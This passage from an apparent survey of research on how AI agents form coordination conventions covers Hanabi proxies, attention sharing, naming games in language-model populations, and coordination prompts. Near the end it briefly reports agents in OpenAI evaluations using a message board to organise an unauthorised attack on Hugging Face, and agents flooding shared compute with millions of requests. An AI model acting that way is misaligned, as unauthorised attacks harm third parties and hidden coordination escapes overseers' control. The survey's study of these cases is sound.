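The last two rows exceed the data limit and are included for comparison. The best two-player entry, off-belief learning, used no human games. A best response to a clone trained on all the games scores 1.5 points higher than off-belief learning, but a best response to a clone trained on the 1,858 open games scores 1.6 points lower.

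Predicting people's moves well did not make an agent a good partner for the proxies. Of the two-player entries scored on prediction, the plain clone predicted human moves best but had the lowest game score. Small errors in Hanabi can greatly reduce the score, and one bad play can lead to a situation that is rare in the records. *Other-Play* had a median score of 19 but an average below 14, so most of its games went well, but many others must have ended at or near zero.

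The proxy method resembles observationally augmented self-play, yet it scored only 12.76 with the open two-player games, which contain about 120,000 moves, whereas twenty moves were enough in the traffic game. One reason may be that the traffic records only had to distinguish left from right, while Hanabi players have many conventions, some for situations that seldom arise. The methods also penalize different things. Lerer and Peysakhovich penalize the agent for differing from the group only in recorded situations, while the proxy method penalizes it for differing from a clone in every situation that comes up in practice, including those where the clone is unreliable.

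Two entries are weak evidence of what their type of method can do. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and current models are much stronger. The IPPO agent came from a single seed and a standard configuration, so the comparison does not show whether the high entropy coefficient of Forkel and colleagues would have made the agent more compatible with human conventions.

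### Do the proxies keep human conventions?

Dizdarević and colleagues found that the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move in 63 percent of positions from unseen games, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones they came from. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. But common situations dominate all these averages, so a proxy could match them and still have lost the finesse, the convention in which a hint about one card means the player should play a different one.

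Fukushima and Puphal looked for such losses by training their own clone on 1,700 of the open games. They measured the convention gap, which is how much less often played cards fail than the literal content of the hints predicts. When the clone played its newest card right after a colour hint on it, the gap was +59.9 percentage points, slightly more than for level 5 of off-belief learning. On plays that followed a colour hint about a different card, the gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. When the clone played a newest card that no hint had touched, the card failed 95.5 percent of the time.

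The researchers conclude that cloning preserves common conventions and loses rare ones. As a control, they cloned level 5 from a similar amount of data, and that clone kept most of its source's conventions. But the test has a weakness. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers measured it with a level-5 partner, which does not use the finesse. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would misread some of that partner's hints as finesses, and its plays would fail. The control clone did not have this problem, because its partner followed the conventions it had learned.

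The proxies in the challenge may have kept more, though Fukushima and Puphal did not measure them. These proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games, and in the control series, clones came closer to their source as the data grew from 1,858 to 20,000 games. The choice of proxy clearly matters. Level 4 of off-belief learning averages 21.04 with these proxies but averaged 16.76 with the older one, which imitated people without further practice. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the real test of their proxies will be games with people.

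### Working out the convention during play

Without records of the group, a newcomer has to identify the convention after the game has started. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* presents a method called TBS, in which the agent does this by predicting what its partner will do next. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean working out what others believe and intend.

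Besides the specialist best response for each group of similar partners, TBS trains one prediction network per group before the meeting, and a general one on all the groups together. In Overcooked, these networks estimate the probability of each of up to 44 next steps, such as taking an onion from a particular pile. The agent then computes a distance for each group i:

D(i) = Σ KL(cᵢ ‖ c)

Here cᵢ is the group network's probability for a next step, and c is the general network's. KL is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The sum runs over all possible next steps and all moments so far. At every moment, the agent picks the group with the smallest distance and follows that group's specialist.

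Suppose that after watching the partner, the general network gives an 80 percent chance that the partner will fetch an onion. A group network that predicts 90 percent adds 0.04 to its group's distance, while one that predicts 20 percent adds 0.83. A few such predictions are enough to separate the groups.

With ten training partners and ten test partners, TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. It did better with a longer record of the partner's behaviour and worse when it chose a specialist less often. Both sets of partners were made by giving each agent random bonuses for actions such as picking up plates, so the test partners had new habits of the same general type as those seen in training.

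TBS starts each game with a specialist picked at random. A wrong pick does little harm in Overcooked, where it wastes only a few of a game's 400 steps, but in Hanabi the first misreading can lose the team a life.

### A signal that both partners can see

Watching the partner also doesn't help if the partner has no convention yet. Two strangers in the card-matching game have to create one as they play. MATE, the method from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, lets them do this by sharing attention maps, much as people follow each other's gaze.

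MATE trains agents with *Other-Play*, so the program has to translate the partner's attention map into the receiver's own labels. It also adds a term to the training loss:

−λ Σ q(e) log p(e)

In this term, p(e) is the share of an agent's attention on object e. The target q(e) is higher the sooner the partner will focus on e, so each agent learns to attend to objects that its partner is about to focus on.

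In the card game, separately trained MATE agents matched 82 percent of the time, but this fell to 20 percent, the rate expected by chance, when the researchers removed either the partner's map or the extra term. The drop without the map is unsurprising, because the agents then learn nothing about each other before they choose. The drop without the extra term resembles the unused light bulb in the cat-and-dog game, because the agents had a signal they could use without penalty but had not learned to use it.

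In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must reach each apple together, MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, while IPPO scored 0.356 and 0.229. Several apples are usually equally good targets, and the MATE agents tended to converge on one, while *Other-Play* agents each attended to their own surroundings. The advantage was less certain in an OvercookedV2 kitchen, where MATE led *Other-Play* by 15 points in cross-play but *Other-Play*'s score had a standard error of 11. The agents' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, and the shared part averaged 11 of the 50 cells each could see, so there was little that both could attend to.

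MATE doesn't need records of the partner or a set of known conventions, but during training it needs a detector that picks out the relevant objects. More importantly, the partner has to broadcast its attention in a form that the newcomer's network can read, and designers would have to agree on that channel in advance. A person's gaze might serve the same purpose, but the paper tested MATE only with other programs.

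## How conventions form in a population through repeated play

Strangers can also form a convention without a special channel if they belong to a group whose members keep meeting. In the usual set-up, two randomly chosen agents meet, each picks one of several equally good options, and both earn a reward if their choices match. Each then adjusts its behaviour and meets another agent. Nobody trains the group as a whole or rewards it for agreeing.

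### How a chance majority grows

Suppose 100 drivers each start by picking a side of the road at random. In more than a third of cases, at least 55 pick the same side. If 55 keep right, keeping right succeeds in about 55 percent of meetings and keeping left in about 45 percent.

Now let each driver remember the last three oncoming drivers and choose the side that would have matched most of them. If a share x of all drivers keeps right, the share that keeps right in the next round is on average

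3x² − 2x³

which is the chance that at least two of the three kept right. From 55 percent, the share rises to 57, 61, 66, 74, 83, 92 and 98 percent, and after eight rounds almost everyone keeps right.

A larger group starts closer to a tie. With 10,000 drivers, the typical chance deviation from half is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 drivers. But near a tie, each round multiplies the lead by 1.5, so the larger group needs only about six more rounds to reach the same lead.

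The learning rule makes a bigger difference. If each driver copied just one oncoming driver, the share in the next round would still be x on average, so the majority would not tend to grow. Chance would eventually bring all 100 drivers to one side, but this would take well over 100 rounds on average.

In self-play, one network often controls every player, so when training changes its preferred side, all the copies switch together. Agents in a population learn separately, so a convention has to spread through their interactions. Two populations that never meet can still each reach full agreement on a different side, as two training runs can.

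### Social learning among reinforcement learners

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) proposes a model in which agents learn conventions by playing repeatedly with different members of a population. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) distinguishes this social learning from repeated play against the same partner. In social learning, an agent ignores who its partner is, so it learns what works with the group.

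These agents are rewarded as soon as they match, so they do not need the joint exploration that made a uniform berry field hard to achieve. However, more options slow them down because random choices match less often. With ten options, two agents choosing at random match in only one meeting out of ten, so early rewards give them little guidance.

A few agents that never adjust can decide which convention forms. If 2 percent of 10,000 drivers always keep left and the rest choose a side at random, about 51 percent start on the left on average. That one-point margin over half is twice the typical chance deviation, so the left starts with a majority about 98 percent of the time. In a group of 100, two such drivers also add one percentage point, but chance variation easily outweighs it.

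The shape of the network can prevent agents from reaching a common convention. In later experiments with the social-learning model, agents always reached one on fully connected, random and ring-shaped networks. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links and most have few, separate local conventions persisted.

Two conventions can persist in one connected population. Suppose there are two groups of four agents, where every agent is linked to the other three in its group and a single link joins the groups. One group keeps left and the other keeps right. The two agents joined by the link between groups each match three of their four neighbours, and would match only one if they switched alone. No agent has a reason to change, although everyone would always match if one whole group switched. As in the climbing game, agents that change one at a time cannot reach the better result.

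### A shared signal with no meaning

Agents can also coordinate better if they all see the same signal, even one unrelated to the task. Suppose a bay can support only one fishing boat a day, and two boats each earn money only from their own catch. If each goes out on a random half of the days, exactly one boat is out half the time. If both can see the date, one can fish on odd days and the other on even days, so exactly one is out every day. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because each boat does best by following the signal as long as the other does too, as drivers do with traffic lights.

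Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested the effect of a common signal on up to 64 deep reinforcement learners in a simulated fishery. Each agent saw only its own past actions and rewards, and chose how hard to fish. Fish were easier to catch when the stock was larger, so restraint could benefit everyone. When every agent also saw the same repeating sequence of arbitrary whole numbers, total welfare rose by 258 percent on average, and by up to 3,306 percent. The range of conditions in which the agents fished sustainably grew by 46 percent on average.

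These agents had individual rewards. If the two boats in the bay shared their income, one could stay at home every day, so the signal would matter less. The signal also doesn't determine which boat goes out on odd days, so boats from two separately trained fleets could both have learned to go out then.

### The naming game

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied how a population comes to use one name for an object. Their model, the naming game, replaces rewards with a simple rule:

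1. Two random agents meet. The speaker says a word from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer already has the word, both delete all their other words.
3. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

Suppose the speaker knows "blip" and "dax" and the hearer knows only "dax". If the speaker says "dax", both keep only that word. If the speaker says "blip", the hearer adds it and knows both. The number of words in the population grows at first, and then one word gradually displaces the others.

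Baronchelli (2026) recounts that the shift to agreement was sharper in larger simulated populations. In 2015, Damon Centola and Baronchelli tried a similar game with people, in which pairs were asked to name the same face and earned money if they chose the same name. One name spread to everyone in well-mixed groups, but local names could persist in more constrained networks.

### Populations of language models

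*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. At each meeting, the prompt gave an agent the rules, ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt did not mention a wider group.

Populations of each of the four models tested converged on a single letter. Three of the four did so by population round 15; a population round is longer when there are more agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing among all 26 letters.

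Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting, the share had risen to 56.3 percent.

The bias came from how the model responded to its record. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. The policy was therefore not symmetry-equivariant, although the first choice alone did not show this.

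Such a bias could even help separate populations of the same model agree with each other, but it would not reliably help populations of different models, because their preferred letters varied.

#### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also let a population settle on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. The driving example shows why there is a tipping point. If everyone keeps right and 10 percent then switch permanently to the left, about 93 percent of the other drivers still keep right in the long run. If more than one ninth (about 11 percent) do so, the rest eventually switch too.

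The tipping point, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, is 10 to 40 percent in theoretical models and was about 25 percent in an experiment with people. With language models, it ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent. The share was larger when the convention was the letter that a population tended to favour. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

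Part of this range may reflect the experimental design. For most models, the minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The model with the 2 percent result was also tested in a larger population, with a memory of only three meetings.

#### Group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the researchers extracted the model's word probabilities for each record once and reused them instead of running the model at every meeting.

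They tested four models on eleven word pairs, chosen partly because earlier work had linked them to social bias. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified a preference. Populations of 24 agents chose "Mexican" over "American" more often than single agents did.
- It created one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
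- It reversed one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

These results concern which word agents choose in order to match a partner, so they say little about how the models would treat people.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6 percent in the smallest groups to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 percent in three progressively larger sizes. A consistent bias toward one word outweighs chance once the group is large enough. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

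For very large groups, Flint and colleagues described the process with an equation for xₖ, the share of agents with record k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that lose record k when they have a new meeting. The sum counts agents that acquire it, where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i will have record k after meeting one with record j. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable and the usual starting point leads to the favoured one. For two word pairs, however, large Llama populations often failed to agree.

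#### Networks and memory

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight fixed networks. Every agent had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. Four networks had short paths between agents, while the other four were more centralised or clustered. The researchers ran each network 18 times with each of three memory lengths, for a total of 432 runs. The table compares the shortest and longest memories:

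| Network | Meetings remembered | Final share of matches | Meetings before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised or clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised or clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rises much above its final level, even if several letters remain. Clustered agents with long memories settled quickly, but often on different letters in different parts of the network. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, apparently because agents held on to outdated evidence. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched less often than other agents because their neighbours favoured different letters.

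### Learning from context and learning by changing weights

A reinforcement learner stores its convention in its weights. The language models' weights never changed in these experiments, so the convention existed only in the agents' records of recent meetings. Without those records, the agents would choose as they did in the first round. The agents in each population also had identical weights, whereas separately trained reinforcement learners can differ in everything they have learned.

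Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested which simple rule best predicted the agents' choices. Fictitious play values an option by how often recent partners chose it:

U = 100b − 50(1 − b)

where b is that option's share of the partner choices in memory. Their reinforcement-learning rule instead uses the average reward the agent itself earned with an option, or zero for an untried one.

The rules differ after a failure. Suppose an agent's only memory is that it chose P and its partner chose J. Fictitious play makes the agent favour J, while the reinforcement-learning rule only counts against P and treats J like the eight other untried letters. Fictitious play fit the agents' behaviour better at every memory length, so they behaved more like Boutilier's learners, which count a partner's past choices, than like agents that repeat whatever has worked. This comparison does not cover neural networks trained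 by policy gradients, which can learn much more complicated responses to their history.

The experiments show that local meetings can produce a common convention under more than one learning rule. They don't show how quickly reinforcement learners would agree, or at what group size a bias would dominate. The language models could use a description of the game, while a reinforcement learner must learn even that matching is rewarded. Because every option gave the same reward, the experiments also don't show whether a population would find the best convention when rewards differ.

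Larger human communities tend to have more structured languages, but *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* notes that simulations with neural agents have not consistently reproduced this. The paper questions the usual assumption that all the agents are alike and examines differences in how fast they learn.

Critics have also argued that the language-model results are indistinguishable from data leakage, meaning the models may be repeating patterns from their training text. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Even with leakage, the groups would still have agreed, but leakage would weaken the claim that they reached agreement through their interactions alone.

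### Conventions outside the naming game

Agents in more open settings do not have to choose from a fixed list, and often gain nothing by matching. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined how agents on a public wiki named themselves. The agents built names such as "Sector61ScoutJan12" from pieces that others had used, copying common pieces more often. A model with only copying and occasional invention produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the data, and its most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432. If matching names brought the agents no benefit, the shared naming style was closer to a fashion than to a convention that solves a coordination problem.

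Baronchelli's essay describes other agents that had more need to coordinate. During OpenAI evaluations, they discovered a message board, where they came to use words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to regulate the use of shared resources. They also used their conventions to organise an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) tracked names in about 2.56 million messages. Nearly 45,000 agents or accounts wrote them, some on a public social network and the rest in 40 grid worlds and eight simulated towns. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few spread. Agents were more likely to adopt names they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. Shorter names spread more in the towns and on the social network. These associations do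 not prove that exposure or brevity caused names to spread.

In follow-up experiments, agents also introduced labels for objects with no distinguishing features. Separate populations settled on different labels, so a newcomer from another population would have had to learn the local ones.

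## Language-model agents that meet without a shared history

In the naming-game experiments, copies of a language model reached agreement by interacting repeatedly. Agents that meet only once have no past interactions to learn from, but their models were trained on much of the same human text. If that text gave the models the same habits, the agents might already have compatible conventions even though nobody trained them together.

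Different models give similar answers to the same open-ended questions, with an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that this work had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added human answers and found that most pairs of models answered more alike than pairs of people did. Repeated answers from one model were still more alike (0.857) than answers from different models (0.750). But these figures measure closeness of meaning, and two texts that differ only in whether a light means "cat" or "dog" could count as very similar.

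### Names and word order as focal points

A written description of the lever game has to name the nine best levers, for example "lever 1" and "lever 2", and list them in some order. The names and order don't affect the payoffs, but two agents that read the same description can coordinate by both pulling lever 1. Other-Play rules this out by shuffling the labels, which removes a useful cue when both agents do see the same labels.

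*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier studies had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players choose from a list of answers and succeed if they pick the same one. The score is the probability that two randomly drawn players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. When asked to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often chose answers with cultural meaning, while models relied more on an option's position in the list or on how central it was.

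Models from the same family matched more often. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list, which is not useful if the partner's list is in a different order. A prompt asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' scores to human level or above.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of language-model agent on nine games that each isolate one coordination problem, including the cat-and-dog game. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the events so far, and then chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both players. The researchers prompted both kinds to coordinate well with independently produced partners.

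The researchers usually tested text agents by pairing two instances of one model, but they paired different models in a few games. They ran each code agent's program with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models. The table shows average scores for code agents from five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The card games are versions of the one used to test the Bayesian action decoder.

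| Game | Safe score | Same program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Cat-and-dog type, ten rounds | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Card game, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Card game, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini's programs always scored 10 with each other, and GPT-5.2's averaged 9.54. With other models' programs, Gemini's averaged −1.63 and GPT-5.2's averaged −3.03. Both models had fairly consistent conventions that other models did not share. Claude's programs averaged −7.50 with each other. These averages come from only six programs per model.

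Text agents also struggled to settle on a shared convention. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither code was inherently better and chose "light on" for "cat" on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed "dog". Across models, text agents scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the barrier.

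When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier when playing Alice, and bailed out when playing Bob if they saw only the light.

Telling a model that its partner was a copy made play worse, though it should have raised the score to 10 if the model had a fixed idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier in about 75 percent of cases, but with this information it did so in about 5 percent and otherwise turned the light on for either pet. One difficulty is that the copies play different roles, so Alice has to predict how the same model would respond to Bob's prompt rather than her own.

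Newer models and more reasoning gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, because it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of almost a point, so they show no clear trend. For three newer models, the researchers counted how often Alice removed the barrier:

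| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe action far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Language models do better at recognising useful plans that ordinary training misses, as in the trampoline-tiger game, and at giving hints that people would understand. In the Hint-Guess game, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must identify it by showing a card from their own hand. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and the target is the blue 2. A hinter with a red 1 and a green 3 should show the green 3, because showing the red 1 would lead the partner to guess their own red 1. Text agents from four models gave the hint a person would give in every test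 that required one such inference, and in 94 percent of tests that combined two. Code agents did poorly because they relied on rules such as sorting the cards.

In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, text agents scored well below the 7.7 points that IPPO scores with a high entropy coefficient. This was often because the player receiving a hint assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, but the hinter had not followed that rule.

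### When alphabetical order helps

The two card games in the table are almost identical, but shared words help in one and hurt in the other. The first player has card 1 or card 2 and can signal which one with action A or C. Action B is safe.

In the version with two equally good codes, the programs nearly always paired A with 1 and C with 2. This pairing follows alphabetical and numerical order, and it earned programs from different models 9.53 points out of 10. A method that ignores labels would get only the 8 points from the safe option.

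In the version with one best code, programs can earn 10 every time only by pairing A with 2 and C with 1. Some did, but others kept to alphabetical order, and the average across models fell to 6.48. The payoffs alone are enough to identify the best code, so the names only add a competing option.

In another game, one lever gives a slightly higher reward than the rest, and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if every agent had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

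Models can also order the same words differently. In the cat-and-dog game, many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they lit the bulb for a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which leaves the bulb off for a cat. Alphabetical order would give the same code, because "off" comes before "on". Translation can change the order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

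Rewording the game changed how the models played, even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the barrier more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light, while Qwen3-14B bailed out more often, especially in German.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose replacing the shared learning method of zero-shot coordination with a coordination-friendly definition. This definition is a short set of written principles that all developers add to their agents' prompts without agreeing on what to do in any particular game.

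Their hand-written version tells an agent to check whether its plan depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a code that an equally good one could replace or roles that two interchangeable players could swap. If so, the agent should choose a different plan. This puts the aim of Other-Play into words but leaves the agent to find the symmetries.

The table shows text agents' average scores with a partner from the same model, before and after the researchers added the definition. In the bridge game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. A collapse takes 1,000 points off the score, and each turn takes off one point.

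| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Cat-and-dog type, ten rounds | 95.80 → 50.00 | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Card game, two equally good codes | 7.80 → 7.78 | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Bridge | −149.69 → −15.86 | −13.00 → −13.72 |

With the definition, the agents solved the single-round cat-and-dog game, but their scores over ten rounds roughly halved. They took the safe option every time and, like off-belief agents, never tried to establish a code. Hayler and colleagues also counted failures, meaning episodes with very low scores, and found fewer with the definition in six of nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Those totals include the ten-round games, where an agent that always earns a safe 50 never counts as failing.

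On the bridge, Grok's average improved because heavily penalized collapses became rarer, but the share of failures rose from 14 to 30 percent. The agents now sometimes waited for each other to go first.

For code agents paired across models, the definition raised the cat-and-dog score from −0.51 to 4.46. In the card game with two equally good codes, it lowered the score from 9.53 to 7.10, because some programs stopped using a code that all of them had been using successfully.

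Showing agents examples of good coordination in three other games worked less well than giving them the definition. In a newer cat-and-dog test with four models, the sixteen pairings averaged 3.3 points with no help, 4.3 with examples and 5.0 with the definition. Each pairing played only five games per condition, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better definition:

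1. A language model proposes several definitions and later rewrites the best ones.
2. Code agents write programs without seeing any definition.
3. A second model, acting as a critic, revises each program until it complies with the definition under test.
4. The revised programs play together, and definitions that lead to higher cross-play scores survive.

The search used only the cat-and-dog and bridge games, with Grok 4.1 Fast writing the programs. The definition it found is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. By this definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. The definition still allows some arbitrary codes.

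This definition outperformed the hand-written one when Grok played as a text agent, and it gave modest gains when programs written by different models played together. When the researchers tried other models, it did not improve play between separate programs written by the same model. Neither definition helped text agents in the small Hanabi game.

### When copies should act differently

Similar habits help agents that need to make the same choice, but hinder agents that need to make different ones. Hayler and colleagues mention two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other go first.

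*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains the difficulty with a game that pays only if two players choose different actions. Identical agents with identical observations have the same action probabilities. If they choose option k with probability p(k), they choose differently with probability

1 − Σ p(k)² ≤ 1 − 1/K

where K is the number of options. With two options, they succeed at most half the time. If they need to match instead, they can succeed every time by always choosing the same option.

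Under the theory in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an agent that expects an exact copy to make the same change of plan will settle on the best plan that all copies can follow together. But when the copies need to act differently and nothing tells them apart, that plan may be no better than choosing at random.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was the same model and had them play single-round games. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Many models did well when they were rewarded for matching. When they had to choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better. The players were numbered 1 and 2, which may have helped these two models choose different actions. The study did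 not test the models without the information about their partner, so it does not show whether that information helped. In teams of two or three with three actions per agent, most open-weight models scored below 0 in nearly every game. The two commercial models did not play the team games because of the cost.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting and matching in the same setting. Two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets. They could collect a splitting target only if exactly one of them chose it, and a matching target only if both did. When all targets were of one type, agents that simply reasoned about the scene completed 40.7 percent of splitting episodes and 96.7 percent of matching ones.

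When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, these results nearly flipped, to 94.7 percent for splitting and 0 percent for matching. The agents had been using list order as a focal point, which helped only when they needed to meet.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the hand-written coordination-friendly definition, whose value depended heavily on the model. With their main model, splitting success rose to 57.3 percent, but matching success fell to 66.7 percent because choosing any one of several similar targets can look arbitrary. With Gemma-4-26B, the definition raised splitting success from 48.7 to 94.0 percent and lowered matching success only from 100 to 91.3 percent.

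The paper's own method, theory of scene, tells each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or both, put the targets in order, and use its role label to find its part. Success exceeded 99 percent for both types of target. Splitting depended on the labels. With the randomness setting at zero, agents without labels succeeded in 0.7 percent of splitting episodes, compared with 92.7 percent for agents called A0 and A1 and 100 percent for agents called leader and follower. However, this method requires developers to agree on more than a coordination-friendly definition does, because its instructions already explain how to divide the work.

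Pairing different models is a less certain remedy. When one of the two agents ran on Gemma-4-26B, average success with the coordination-friendly definition rose from 53.3 to 82.2 percent. But two Gemma agents also averaged 82.2 percent, so the gain may have come from Gemma's ability rather than from the difference between the agents.

Language-model agents can also overcrowd a shared resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to use a system with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent, although the two groups' conditions were not fully matched. Three agents that each used a one-place system at random a third of the time would overload it in only 25.9 percent of rounds.

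Similar reasoning may not explain all of that excess. The agents also earned a point for staying out when the system was overloaded and lost one for staying out when it was not. With these payoffs, three self-interested agents choosing at random would each use a one-place system half the time and overload it in 50 percent of rounds.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes crowding in less artificial tasks. When 30 agents running on the same model started a software project together, 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that had to share limited computing capacity sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all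 run on its models.
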